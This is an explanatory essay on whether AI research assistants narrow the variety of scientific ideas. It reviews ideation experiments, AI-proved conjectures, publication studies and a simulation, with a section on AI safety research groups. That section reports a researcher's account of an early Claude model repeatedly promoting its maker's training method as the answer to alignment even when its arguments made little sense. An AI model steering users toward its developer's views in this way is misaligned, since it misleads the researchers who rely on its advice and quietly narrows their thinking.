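The researchers had little time for incubation. They had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. On average, they ranked their idea in about the top 43 per cent of ideas they had worked on, so it was close to typical for them and far from their best. Of the 49 researchers, 37 thought of their idea for the study and 12 already had one. If ideas improve with time, those 12 ideas should have scored higher, but with groups this small, the study could reliably detect only a gap of about 1.2 points or more,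 which is larger than the AI's lead.

The AI's ideas were also repetitive. Of the 4,000 it wrote on each topic, only about 200 were left after the researchers removed near-duplicates, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked the model not to repeat them.

For Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 43 researchers carried out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones, assigned at random within their preferred topics. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper about each project. New reviews, again blind, gave these average scores:

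| | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: finished project | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower, but with only 43 projects, none of the final differences was significant. The follow-up is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI's proposals, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

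Reviewers who read a proposal often assumed the method would work, while those who read a finished project could see if it barely beat a simpler method, cost too much to run or lacked an obvious comparison. The researchers who carried out the ideas also had to keep the core method even if the results were disappointing. Ruth could change a method that wasn't working, so an AI idea might be worth more to her than these scores suggest.

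### The kinds of idea that models favour

Scores for single ideas can't show whether a model keeps producing the same kind of idea. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, tested for this repetition using 11,683 papers from machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they used a language model to extract the main idea and identify four to eight earlier papers it drew on. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked each for a new idea, which gave them nine AI ideas to compare with each human one.

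Another model sorted every idea in two ways. It chose one of seven reasons why the work was needed:

- findings that contradict each other
- a missing explanation
- a mismatch in scope
- a lack of evidence
- separate lines of work that nobody has connected
- a risk of failure
- a shortage of some resource

It also classified the work's contribution as one of seven types: combining existing approaches, extending one to new cases, making one more robust, deriving a formal result, mapping something empirically, building something, or optimising something. Two of the researchers checked the sorting on 150 papers and mostly agreed with it, although the team had used the same papers to refine the categories.

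| | Human papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas motivated by connecting separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| Ideas that mainly combine existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |
| Effective number of reasons, out of 7 | 6.1 | 2.9 to 4.4 |
| Effective number of contributions, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.1 to 5.5 |

The last two rows convert the entropy figures that Chen and colleagues report into equivalent numbers of equally common categories. Entropy measures how evenly ideas are spread over the categories, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an entropy of *H* is equivalent to 7^*H* such categories. The reasons in the human papers were spread over nearly the whole range, while those from the models were only as spread out as they would be over three or four equally common categories.

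A typical model idea for Ruth would be to integrate her detector with a method for measuring uncertainty, while a person might replace the part of the detector that responds to tone. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34 per cent of one-sentence summaries of ideas from the two models that Chen and colleagues examined most closely, compared with 2 per cent for human papers. For "replace", the figures were 0.9 per cent and 9.1 per cent.

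The pattern held in every family of models, in both machine learning and the natural sciences, and with differently worded prompts. Giving two models summaries of the full earlier papers instead of abstracts brought their ideas no closer to the human papers. When two models reasoned at length before answering, their ideas moved further away. For one of them, Qwen3-8B, the share of ideas that connected separate lines of work rose from 50 to 71 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas were as specific as the human ones and less formulaic, but it still favoured connecting separate lines of work.

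The task may exaggerate the difference, though. Someone asked to find gaps across a handful of abstracts will naturally think of connecting them. The researchers who wrote the human papers never did this task. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers also draw on failed attempts, colleagues and unwritten knowledge. A fairer comparison would give researchers the same abstracts and request. The human ideas had also held up in experiments and passed peer review, while the models' ideas were first attempts.

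Some of the difference may come from wording. In *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish human research ideas from those of older models. The best scored over 90 on summaries of the ideas, where guessing would score about 50, and words such as "hybrid" and "adaptive" helped identify the AI ideas. After five rounds of rewriting, the best score was about 65. Repeated rewriting can also blur an idea, so the lower score doesn't show that the human and AI ideas were alike. But a model that often uses the word "integrate" could make an ordinary idea look like a combination.

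### Similar problems, different approaches

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write research proposals on problems the agents chose themselves. They then compared the proposals with 11,566 papers that people published in those areas in 2026. Another model judged whether a proposal and a paper had the same problem, motivation, approach or research plan.

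Overall, the models' proposals matched the ideas in human papers only 18 per cent as well as the human papers matched one another. The table gives the results for two of the six models when they had no assigned topic, averaged over the four areas:

| Part of the idea | 2026 papers matched by another 2026 paper | Matched by Llama 4 Scout | Matched by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 24% | 6.2% | 1.7% |
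| Motivation | 36% | 11.2% | 1.9% |
| Approach | 5.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Research plan | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.02% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that models can identify what to work on but struggle to turn a problem into a concrete approach. This conclusion needs care because human papers also share problems about five times as often as they share approaches, since an approach is more specific. The gap is no larger for Llama 4 Scout. It is larger for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which matches problems about nine times as often as approaches, but its figure for approaches comes from only about 20 papers.

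Each set also contained far fewer proposals than there were human papers, which gave the models fewer chances of a match. Zhong and colleagues tested this by having two models write as many proposals as there were papers. Matches rose slowly and levelled off well below the human figure, so the small number of proposals explains only a little of the gap.

A proposal that matches no human paper isn't necessarily bad. Perhaps nobody thought of the idea, or someone is still working on it, or someone tried it and had nothing to publish. A model whose every idea was brilliant and completely new would score zero for matching. Two further results from the same study show that matching doesn't measure quality:

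- Eleven reviewers scored 96 of the proposals and 96 of the papers out of 100. Human papers that matched no proposal averaged 49 overall, and those that matched one averaged 50.
- Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest overall rating of the six models, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched among the fewest and got the highest, 46.9, close to the human average of 49.5. Each model's rating comes from only about 16 proposals.

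Zhong and colleagues nevertheless regard the unmatched AI proposals as weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. Reviewers gave them almost the same overall rating as matched AI proposals (38 against 39) but a lower chance of success (47 against 54). The lower chance of success is some evidence of weakness, but Si and colleagues' follow-up showed that reviewers can be bad at predicting the results of an untested idea. Reviewers also guessed 86 per cent of the time that an AI had written the proposals, which may have influenced their scores.

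The AI proposals repeated one another more than the human papers did, but assigning topics reduced the repetition. Human papers on machine learning systems scored 85 for diversity of ideas. Proposals from K2 Horizon, a recent model, scored 49 when its agents chose freely and 83 when each agent had an assigned topic. Giving an AI a researcher's own question may have a similar effect.

### Solving problems, choosing experiments and finding questions

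These findings don't rule out original ideas from AI. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts with results on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given an unreleased model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63 per cent of the 372 were full solutions and another 27 per cent solved special cases. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs. The model fully solved about 6 per cent of the roughly 4,000 problems, a remarkably high rate for open problems. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average.

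At least one proof used an approach that specialists hadn't expected. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no fast method can do even slightly better than a standard approximation. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes her in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) as saying that the AI had invented "a completely new bizarre code", which she called "alien craziness". That is hard to describe as merely combining nearby papers. She also thought there might be a more natural proof that uses a code people already understand.

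AI has also overturned experts' expectations. The number of steps needed to multiply two large *n* by *n* tables of numbers grows roughly as *n* to some power, and many experts were confident that the lowest possible power was 2. In November, OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes this result alongside AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the difficulty of computing with algebraic formulas.

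People had posed all of these problems. Posing a problem can take a lot of work, as the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture shows. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed it in 2009 (Aaronson, 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). It concerns polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose value stays between 0 and 1. The conjecture says that if the value varies substantially as the inputs change, at least one input must have a noticeable influence on it. That influence can't shrink faster than the inverse of some fixed power of the polynomial's degree.

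Aaronson and Ambainis had also proved that, if the conjecture was true, quantum computers could need only polynomially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers to answer yes-or-no questions on most inputs. A research system at the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI), running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof 17 years after these two people had posed the question and shown why it mattered. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) includes a version of the proof that a computer has checked in full.

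Choosing experiments is a different skill because the answers come from observation rather than proof. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) poses eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or adapting a trained model to a task. A model or a human expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments in every case. Each attempt could use one powerful chip for up to 40 hours, spread over up to five days.

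Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing experts and AI models needed to reach the same score. A model that needed 10 hours of computing where an expert needed 20 was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% CI 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 24 experts could not use AI to design experiments, so the study doesn't compare the model with researchers who do.

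Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the literature in any of the 540 model submissions they classified, or in any of the experts' submissions. Of the experts' submissions, 72 per cent combined known components, 20 per cent tuned an existing recipe and 8 per cent changed a component. The experts invented no new component even though their five days included nights and waiting time in which ideas could incubate. Problems with quick, reliable scores may reward good combinations more than inventions.

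Real research often has no such score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the efficiency of two models fell by about half, although the drop wasn't statistically significant with so few problems. Unlike the best experts, one strong model rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was luck.

Neither the proofs nor TasteVal tested whether AI can find questions worth asking. Jaffe and Sherburn count picking problems as part of research taste but did not measure it. *IdeaTaste* comes closest, because its agents chose their own problems, but it compared those choices with what people published in the following eight months. It could take years to see that a new question is important, and experts often disagree about proposals in the meantime, as Anthropic found in AI safety.

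### Whether human incubation now matters less or more

This evidence could mean that human incubation matters less because AI can supply the originality. That interpretation is most convincing when someone has already posed the problem and the answer is easy to check. Poincaré had chosen his question before he boarded the omnibus, where he thought of a step towards the answer. If he had wanted only the proof, and a model could have found one in three hours, he would have lost little by skipping incubation. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture suggests that this can be true even when the answer requires a strange new idea.

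The other reading is that human incubation matters more because human ideas add what AI ideas lack. Chen and colleagues' figures show how this could happen. Suppose models produce nine out of ten ideas in a field, and both people and models keep their present habits. Ideas that replace part of an existing method would fall from 9.1 per cent of the total to about 1.7 per cent:

0.1 × 9.13 + 0.9 × 0.92 ≈ 1.7

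People would produce only a tenth of all ideas but just over half of the ideas of this kind. Losing one person's idea would then reduce the field's variety more than it does now. This calculation uses two fairly lightweight models, and stronger ones might have different tendencies. It also assumes that people who use AI would keep having the kinds of ideas they have without it, which the experiments on AI suggestions give reason to doubt.

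Moshkovitz's comments support both readings. The AI proved the conjecture she had worked on, by a route she found alien. But she also imagined a future in which mathematics would be "heavenly" for people with vision and creative ideas, because AI could help check and carry out those ideas. In that future, AI would make each good human idea more valuable by making it easier to pursue.

However, even if human ideas differ from AI ideas in useful ways, the second reading does not show that the difference comes from incubation. It could come from years of failed experiments, conversations with colleagues or knowledge of a particular laboratory. In that case, preparation and contact with other people would be worth protecting, but breaks might not be. None of these comparisons recorded whether people had their ideas at their desks or away from them.

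The best available evidence for a link comes from Gable and colleagues' diary study, in which ideas for new projects came during mind wandering more often than ideas about existing projects did. If that holds for researchers today, breaks may matter most for finding questions, the part of research where there is least evidence that AI can replace people. But the study pooled physicists with writers, and it can't establish that the breaks caused the ideas.

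Repeating the diaries with researchers who use AI could provide the missing evidence. Judges could sort the recorded ideas into Chen and colleagues' categories without knowing where each one arose, and other researchers could carry out a random sample of the ideas. If ideas from breaks were no different from ideas at the desk, and no better when tried, the case for protecting incubation would be much weaker.

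Until someone does this, the two readings apply to different parts of Ruth's work. Her faulty detector is a posed problem, and she can test an explanation in a day or two, so an assistant that suggests several explanations could easily help her more than a walk would. She has no quick way to test her choice of what to study after the detector, and the evidence that AI could make that choice for her is much weaker.

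## Publication records since researchers took up AI

Ruth's choice of what to study next matters to her field mainly if many other researchers make the same choice with help from the same assistant. If they do, their papers should be growing more alike, as people's ideas did in most of the experiments on AI suggestions. Several groups have looked for such changes in millions of published papers.

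### AI as a research method

The best-known of these studies is mostly about a different use of AI. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to use titles and abstracts to identify papers that had used AI. Its labels agreed well with human experts' (an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect), and it identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

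Most of these papers used AI to analyse data. The most common techniques included support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which sort data or recognise images and are much older than ChatGPT. A biologist who trained a network to count birds in photographs would belong to this group, but one who asked a chatbot what to study would belong only if the abstract mentioned it. Hao and colleagues also left out computer science and mathematics, so they probably wouldn't have included Ruth's papers at all.

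Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.3 years to lead a project, compared with 8.7 for the others. Part of the gap in output could be because productive scientists have more chances to count as AI users. If every paper had a 1 per cent chance of using AI, someone with 30 papers would have a 26 per cent chance of using it at least once, and someone with three papers only a 3 per cent chance. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

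To measure the range of topics, researchers turned papers into embeddings and repeatedly drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same discipline. In each set, they measured the distance from the average embedding to the farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63 per cent shorter for AI papers, which also clustered more tightly around particular topics.

This figure compares AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it, although Hao and colleagues write in their abstract that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics by that amount. Papers that share any method, such as brain scanning, would probably cover a narrower range of topics than papers in general. AI papers were also so rare that two papers picked at random from the whole collection would both use AI only about once in 18,000 tries. The narrow range of AI papers could hardly affect the variety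 of science as a whole unless AI had drawn scientists away from more varied work.

That could become a bigger concern as AI methods spread. In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) searched 227 million works and separated those that used AI from those that only discussed it. They estimate that, among 2024 works in the physical sciences and engineering that reported a method, 10.7 per cent used AI. Like Hao and colleagues, they found that research using AI concentrated on fewer topics.

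Hao and colleagues suspect that AI draws scientists towards topics with plenty of data. If so, an AI system that supplies missing data should draw them towards topics that had little. AlphaFold apparently did this by predicting the structures of proteins, including many that nobody had determined by experiment. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold later grew by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on other proteins. The effect of an AI method on the variety of research therefore depends on what the method makes easier. We can infer little from either finding about researchers who ask an assistant for ideas.

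### Topics before and after ChatGPT

A comparison over time is closer to the question. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, analysed the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each discipline and year, they picked 100,000 random pairs of papers and compared the technical terms in them. The distance between two papers is 0 if they use the same terms in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no terms in common. The average was close to 1 everywhere, so the changes are tiny. The table gives them in thousandths of a point per year:

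| Discipline | Yearly change up to 2022 | Yearly change after 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | −1.86 | −1.13 |
| Mathematics | −0.16 | +0.25 |
| Physics | −0.27 | −0.12 |
| Health sciences | −0.18 | −0.66 |
| Life sciences | −0.15 | −0.52 |

Topics in physics and mathematics stayed about as varied as before. Computer science papers grew steadily more alike, but this trend began long before ChatGPT and slowed slightly after its release. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the growing similarity to the field's increasing focus on deep learning and generative AI. "Large language models" was not among the thousand most common terms in computer science in 2015, but by 2025 it ranked 21st.

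The results for the health and life sciences are harder to interpret. Much of the large apparent rise in similarity between their papers after 2022 came from standard text about licences, data access and authors' roles. Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such phrases to get the figures in the table. They think the remaining decline probably comes from standard text they missed, but they didn't confirm this. They may also have removed some real similarity, because their list included phrases such as "study design" and "statistical analysis", which can be part of the research itself.

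In the health sciences, one of their tests favoured a faster decline after 2022 by about 7 to 1. The evidence disappeared when they left out 2025, so they advise against treating the faster decline as lasting, which is sensible with only three years of data after 2022. But papers take time to appear, so an effect of AI on ideas might well show up first in the latest year, and it is worth looking again in 2027.

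A flat average distance is also weak evidence that researchers aren't having the same ideas. The physics papers number about 48,000 a year. If each were one of eleven identical copies, there would be only about 4,400 different papers. But two papers picked at random would be copies of each other only about once in 4,800 tries, so the average distance would fall by only 0.0002, which is less than its ordinary variation from year to year. The method can detect a whole discipline converging on a few subjects, but it would miss eleven laboratories accepting the same explanation for a faulty detector.

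### Scientists entering new fields

Individual scientists seem to have broadened their work. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. The average scientist published in 2.3 fields in 2022 and 2.8 in 2025, which is 15.6 per cent more than the earlier trend predicted. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4 to 35.5 per cent. In 2025 their collaborators came from an average of 5.2 fields, compared with the 4.4 predicted from the trend.

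Zheng and colleagues' sampling may exaggerate these increases. They included only scientists who had at least three papers in a biomedical archive from 2023 to 2025 and three earlier publications, which could date from any time before 2022. The sample therefore favours scientists who published often after 2022, and scientists who publish more usually publish in more fields. The increase remained when the researchers controlled for the number of papers, so the sampling is unlikely to explain all of it.

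Zheng and colleagues also compared scientists whose recent papers read as if AI had helped write them with similar scientists whose papers didn't. The heavy AI users worked in more fields, but they had done so for years before ChatGPT. The gap widened after 2022. They conclude that adventurous scientists were more likely to take up AI, and that AI may then have reinforced their habits.

Established scientists moved further from their previous work after 2022, while junior scientists hardly changed. Established scientists have had years to prepare in one field before moving to another, so an assistant may help them apply what they already know. Junior scientists may also have more to lose by changing direction, since they need a recognisable speciality to get a job.

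Reading habits suggest the same conclusion. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that scientists who started to write with AI became 11.9 per cent more likely to cite books, and that the works they cited were newer and slightly less cited than before. These changes could give scientists more varied material to think about, or they could mean that an assistant suggested references the scientists barely read.

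### Novelty and wording

Safari and Babaei (2026), in *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT*, measured the novelty of 13,847 articles from 44 journals in information systems, the study of how organisations use computing. They scored each article by the distance between its title and abstract and those of the ten most similar articles from the previous two years.

After 2022, novelty fell by 0.176 standard deviations more for articles whose first author worked in a non-English-dominant country than for articles from English-dominant countries. The first group had started 0.201 ahead, so the two groups ended up almost level. Safari and Babaei rescaled the scores to have the same average every year, so their result can't show whether the field as a whole became less novel.

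The lead may partly reflect wording. If researchers in Brazil and Japan used to write in slightly unusual English and now have an assistant polish their abstracts, those abstracts would move closer to everyone else's even if the researchers asked the same questions as before. In *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025) studied 5.65 million articles from non-English-speaking countries and found that those with signs of AI help moved closer to American scientific writing than other articles from the same countries did. The effect was strongest where the authors' language was most distant from English.

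Filimonovic and colleagues compared articles only within the same field and year, but embeddings still mix style with content. The researchers suspect that health research looked more alike during the pandemic because so much of it was about COVID-19, and less alike once that work declined. In a study that starts in 2021, the end of the pandemic could look like an effect of AI.

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, studied 69,209 health informatics papers. Papers with signs of AI help had abstracts closer to the centre of their topics than other papers did, but they cited work on a wider range of topics. Feng and colleagues point out that a paper close to the norms of its field may still contain a new method or finding.

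### How individuals can broaden while a field narrows

These results can all be true. Suppose four scientists each work on a different topic, and then each starts writing half their papers about language models. Each scientist now covers two topics instead of one, and the group covers five instead of four. But half of the group's papers are now about language models, so the chance that two papers picked at random are on different topics falls from 75 to about 69 per cent.

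This may be roughly what has happened in computer science. It doesn't describe the biomedical scientists, because Zheng and colleagues found that papers in the major fields became more evenly spread over about 3,000 topics. Bekkerman and colleagues found a small decline in health research, but the two findings need not conflict. A cancer researcher who moves into engineering adds to the variety of topics, but her papers may still share many terms with those of her former colleagues.

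### What else could explain the changes

The example of the four scientists also shows that a field can narrow even if AI didn't supply the ideas. Scientists may have had their own ideas about language models because the subject had become important, well funded or useful. To remove this effect, researchers can leave out papers about AI, as Kusumegi and colleagues did with the core AI subjects when they measured productivity. But AI has spread into so many subjects that deciding which papers to exclude is increasingly hard.

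The delay between an idea and its publication blurs any comparison of papers from before and after ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and most journal articles from early 2023 must have begun as ideas before then. Counting those articles as "after" makes a real effect look smaller. For the same reason, even papers from 2025 may reflect assistants much weaker than today's, which can run whole experiments. Using submission dates would help, but they still come months or years after the idea.

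The most serious problem is that none of these studies observed anyone using an assistant. Researchers mostly infer its use from wording, and authors rarely disclose it. In *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, Cokyasar (2026) found that words typical of language models had risen 82 per cent above their earlier trend in engineering abstracts. Yet only 3.7 per cent of the articles sampled from 2025 disclosed using AI writing tools. The words that suggest AI use also change over time. Bekkerman and colleagues found that "delve", once a well-known sign of ChatGPT, peaked in 2024 and then fell sharply.

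Even a perfect detector of AI writing would not identify which ideas came from AI. Judging ideas by wording would misclassify both a researcher who spends months on her own idea and has an assistant tidy the abstract, and one who takes an idea from an assistant but writes every word himself. Still, Zheng and colleagues cite a survey of 816 scientists in which those who wrote with AI were at least twice as likely as the others to use it for tasks such as framing ideas. But as AI writing becomes normal, few scientists who write without it will be left for comparison. The title of *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) suggests that biomedicine has already reached that point.

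### Incubation and homogenization

Publication records provide almost no evidence about incubation, because a paper doesn't show where its author had the idea, and the records can't include ideas that people never had. If a researcher spent her evenings prompting an AI and so missed an idea for a new project, she would publish something else, and her record might look better because she had published more.

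The records are more informative about homogenization. They give good evidence that scientific wording has converged and that papers using AI as a method cluster on fewer topics than other papers. Outside computer science, they show no clear narrowing of topics since 2022, though the health sciences need watching, so a sudden, field-wide collapse in variety is unlikely, at least up to 2025. But these measures would barely detect a group losing most of its different ideas about a problem while staying on the same topic.

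Looking for the kinds of idea that models favour, such as connecting separate lines of work, would be a more sensitive test. If a tenth of new papers took their main idea from one of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, the share of papers that aim to connect separate lines of work would rise from 12 to about 16 or 17 per cent. Researchers could detect this rise with a few thousand papers. To attribute it to AI, they would also need to show that it began after 2022 and was larger among scientists who said they used an assistant to find ideas.

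## What the evidence means for AI safety research groups

An unnoticed loss of variety might do more harm in AI safety than in most fields, because its researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing serious damage. Some, like Ruth, build tools to detect what a model is doing, while others work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

### Why variety may matter more in AI safety

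AI safety researchers disagree about which projects are worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten of them to score 135 research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. When the scores of two researchers who hadn't talked to each other implied a preference between the same two proposals, those preferences matched only 53 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

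Recordings of later discussions show that about 23 per cent of the disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. Another 21 per cent came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and ease. In 17 per cent of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. The proposals also all came from one model, so they may have been harder to tell apart than proposals by different people.

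Suppose only one of five approaches to a problem will work, and nobody can tell which. If ten research groups each choose an approach at random, there is an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one of them chooses correctly. If all ten follow the same assistant's recommendation, and it is no better than a random choice, the chance is 20 per cent. But if the recommendation were 90 per cent likely to be right, following it would give about the same chance of success as choosing separately, and would put ten groups on the likely approach instead of about two. How much variety matters depends on how likely the recommendation is to be right.

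It also depends on how soon researchers discover a mistake. Ruth can test an explanation for her faulty detector in a day or two, but she can't test whether a safety method will still work on an AI system nobody has built yet. Baig and colleagues point out that misalignment research often involves forecasts of this kind. If eleven laboratories share a wrong assumption about future systems, they could keep it for years.

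Safety researchers may also be using assistants made by the companies whose models they study. One researcher who discussed alignment with early versions of Claude found that it kept presenting Constitutional AI, a method its maker Anthropic had used to train it, as the solution, even when its arguments made little sense. The researcher suspected that Anthropic had only meant Claude to know some facts about itself. This is one person's experience with models that are now old. But if today's assistants have similar leanings, each would nudge its users towards its maker's view of safety, and people who rely on the same assistant would find this hard to notice by comparing notes.

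### The case for heavy use

Parts of AI safety are closer to the case where the most promising idea is probably right. Once a group has agreed that a monitor should catch more sabotage without raising more false alarms, it has a fixed problem and a quick test. It loses little if everyone tries the same promising idea first, and AI agents that can run the tests overnight would help it a lot.

Some safety researchers also think the field is short of people who understand why the obvious ideas fail, and doubt that it is short of new ideas. They reason that nearly every idea picked at random will run into an obstacle that experts already know about. If they are right, an assistant that explained those obstacles to newcomers would be more useful than one that supplied more ideas.

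The strongest reason for urgency is that other people are using AI to make AI more capable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. No task reached full autonomy. At the level just below, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise.

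A person still supplies those instructions, so the 26 per cent is little evidence of where the ideas came from. It covers AI development in general rather than safety research, and Claude was judging its own contribution. Outsiders also can't easily check how much faster the work has become. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, drew on internal evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR's staff found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

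Even so, a safety group that avoided AI while developers used it this heavily could fall behind. The researcher who noticed Claude's fondness for Constitutional AI argued in 2024 that language models were speeding up AI development more than the work of making it safe. They were useful for programming at the time, but gave bland agreement or confident nonsense when asked about the more philosophical side of alignment. The researcher proposed pairing safety researchers with engineers, who would build assistants around the safety researchers' detailed feedback.

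This was an argument for more use of AI and for a different kind of assistant, one that would ask what a person had in mind before answering. The researchers testing it would have their own approach to safety. Without one, a group whose only plan was to use AI to speed up safety research would have no research to speed up. The complaint about AI's ability has weakened considerably in mathematics, where AI has since proved famous conjectures. It is less clear how far it has weakened for judging what to work on.

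Baig and colleagues tested that by selecting 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was confident, after discussion, that one proposal was much better. Other researchers agreed with these choices 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time when it reasoned at length and 48 per cent when it reasoned briefly. None of the other models did clearly better than chance. The test was in August 2026, so newer models may have narrowed the gap. The benchmark also measures agreement with experienced researchers, who could be wrong.

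The models put too much weight on the question each proposal responded to, which matters for anyone who asks an assistant for ideas. Both the researchers and the models were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. When Baig and colleagues removed the questions, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. An assistant that makes this error would favour projects that fit Ruth's question about medical data over one that showed her it was the wrong question.

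Models seem to do better at choosing the next step within a project. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Anthropic compared Claude's choices with researchers' choices at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. The case for heavy use is therefore good once a group has chosen its problem, but weaker while it is still choosing.

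### A simulation of researchers who share an AI

A simulation can compare how a research field develops with and without AI, which is impossible with a real field. *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, by O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, presents an agent-based model, in which 100 simulated researchers follow simple rules and the programmers observe how the group behaves.

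Each researcher has a strategy made of 20 yes-or-no decisions about tools, beliefs and methods, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million, possible strategies. The score of a strategy *d* is the average of 20 contributions, one for each decision:

*f*(*d*) = (*φ*₁ + *φ*₂ + … + *φ*₂₀) / 20

Each contribution *φ* depends on its own decision and on *K* others, with the values set at random. When *K* is 0, a researcher can settle every decision separately. As *K* rises, the landscape of scores becomes more rugged, with many peaks of different heights. A smaller example with two of Ruth's decisions shows why this matters:

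| | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| New data | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If Ruth starts with the old data and the old detector and changes one at a time, either change makes her score worse, so she stays at 0.6 and never finds 0.9.

In some rounds, the simulated researchers look at the colleagues they are connected to and copy the best strategy if it beats their own. In the others, they change one decision at random and keep the change if it helps. Researchers with AI can also ask it about four of the 20 decisions. A uniform AI gives every researcher who asks the choices of the best performers. A personalised AI tries all 16 combinations of the four decisions and recommends the one that works best with that researcher's other 16 decisions.

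O'Brien and colleagues tried two ways of using the AI. Researchers either asked it instead of copying a colleague, as they might when using it to digest the literature, or instead of searching for themselves. The query rate is how often they chose the AI when they had the chance:

| A query replaces | Query rate | Group with the best final score | Group with the uniform AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a colleague | 25% | Everyone has personalised AI | Started well, then settled on a poor solution |
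| Copying a colleague | 75% | Half have personalised AI | Lost variety even faster |
| Own search | 25% | Everyone has personalised AI, narrowly | Worst |
| Own search | 75% | Half have personalised AI | Worst |

In the last case, the group in which everyone had personalised AI did worse than the group without any. Researchers spent a quarter of all rounds copying, so querying the AI in 75 per cent of the remaining rounds cut each researcher's own search from 75 to about 19 per cent of all rounds. The AI's advice helped early on but later brought almost no gain, and the researchers still kept asking for it. The group in which half had AI did best because the AI users made fast early progress, the others kept searching, and everyone could copy what worked.

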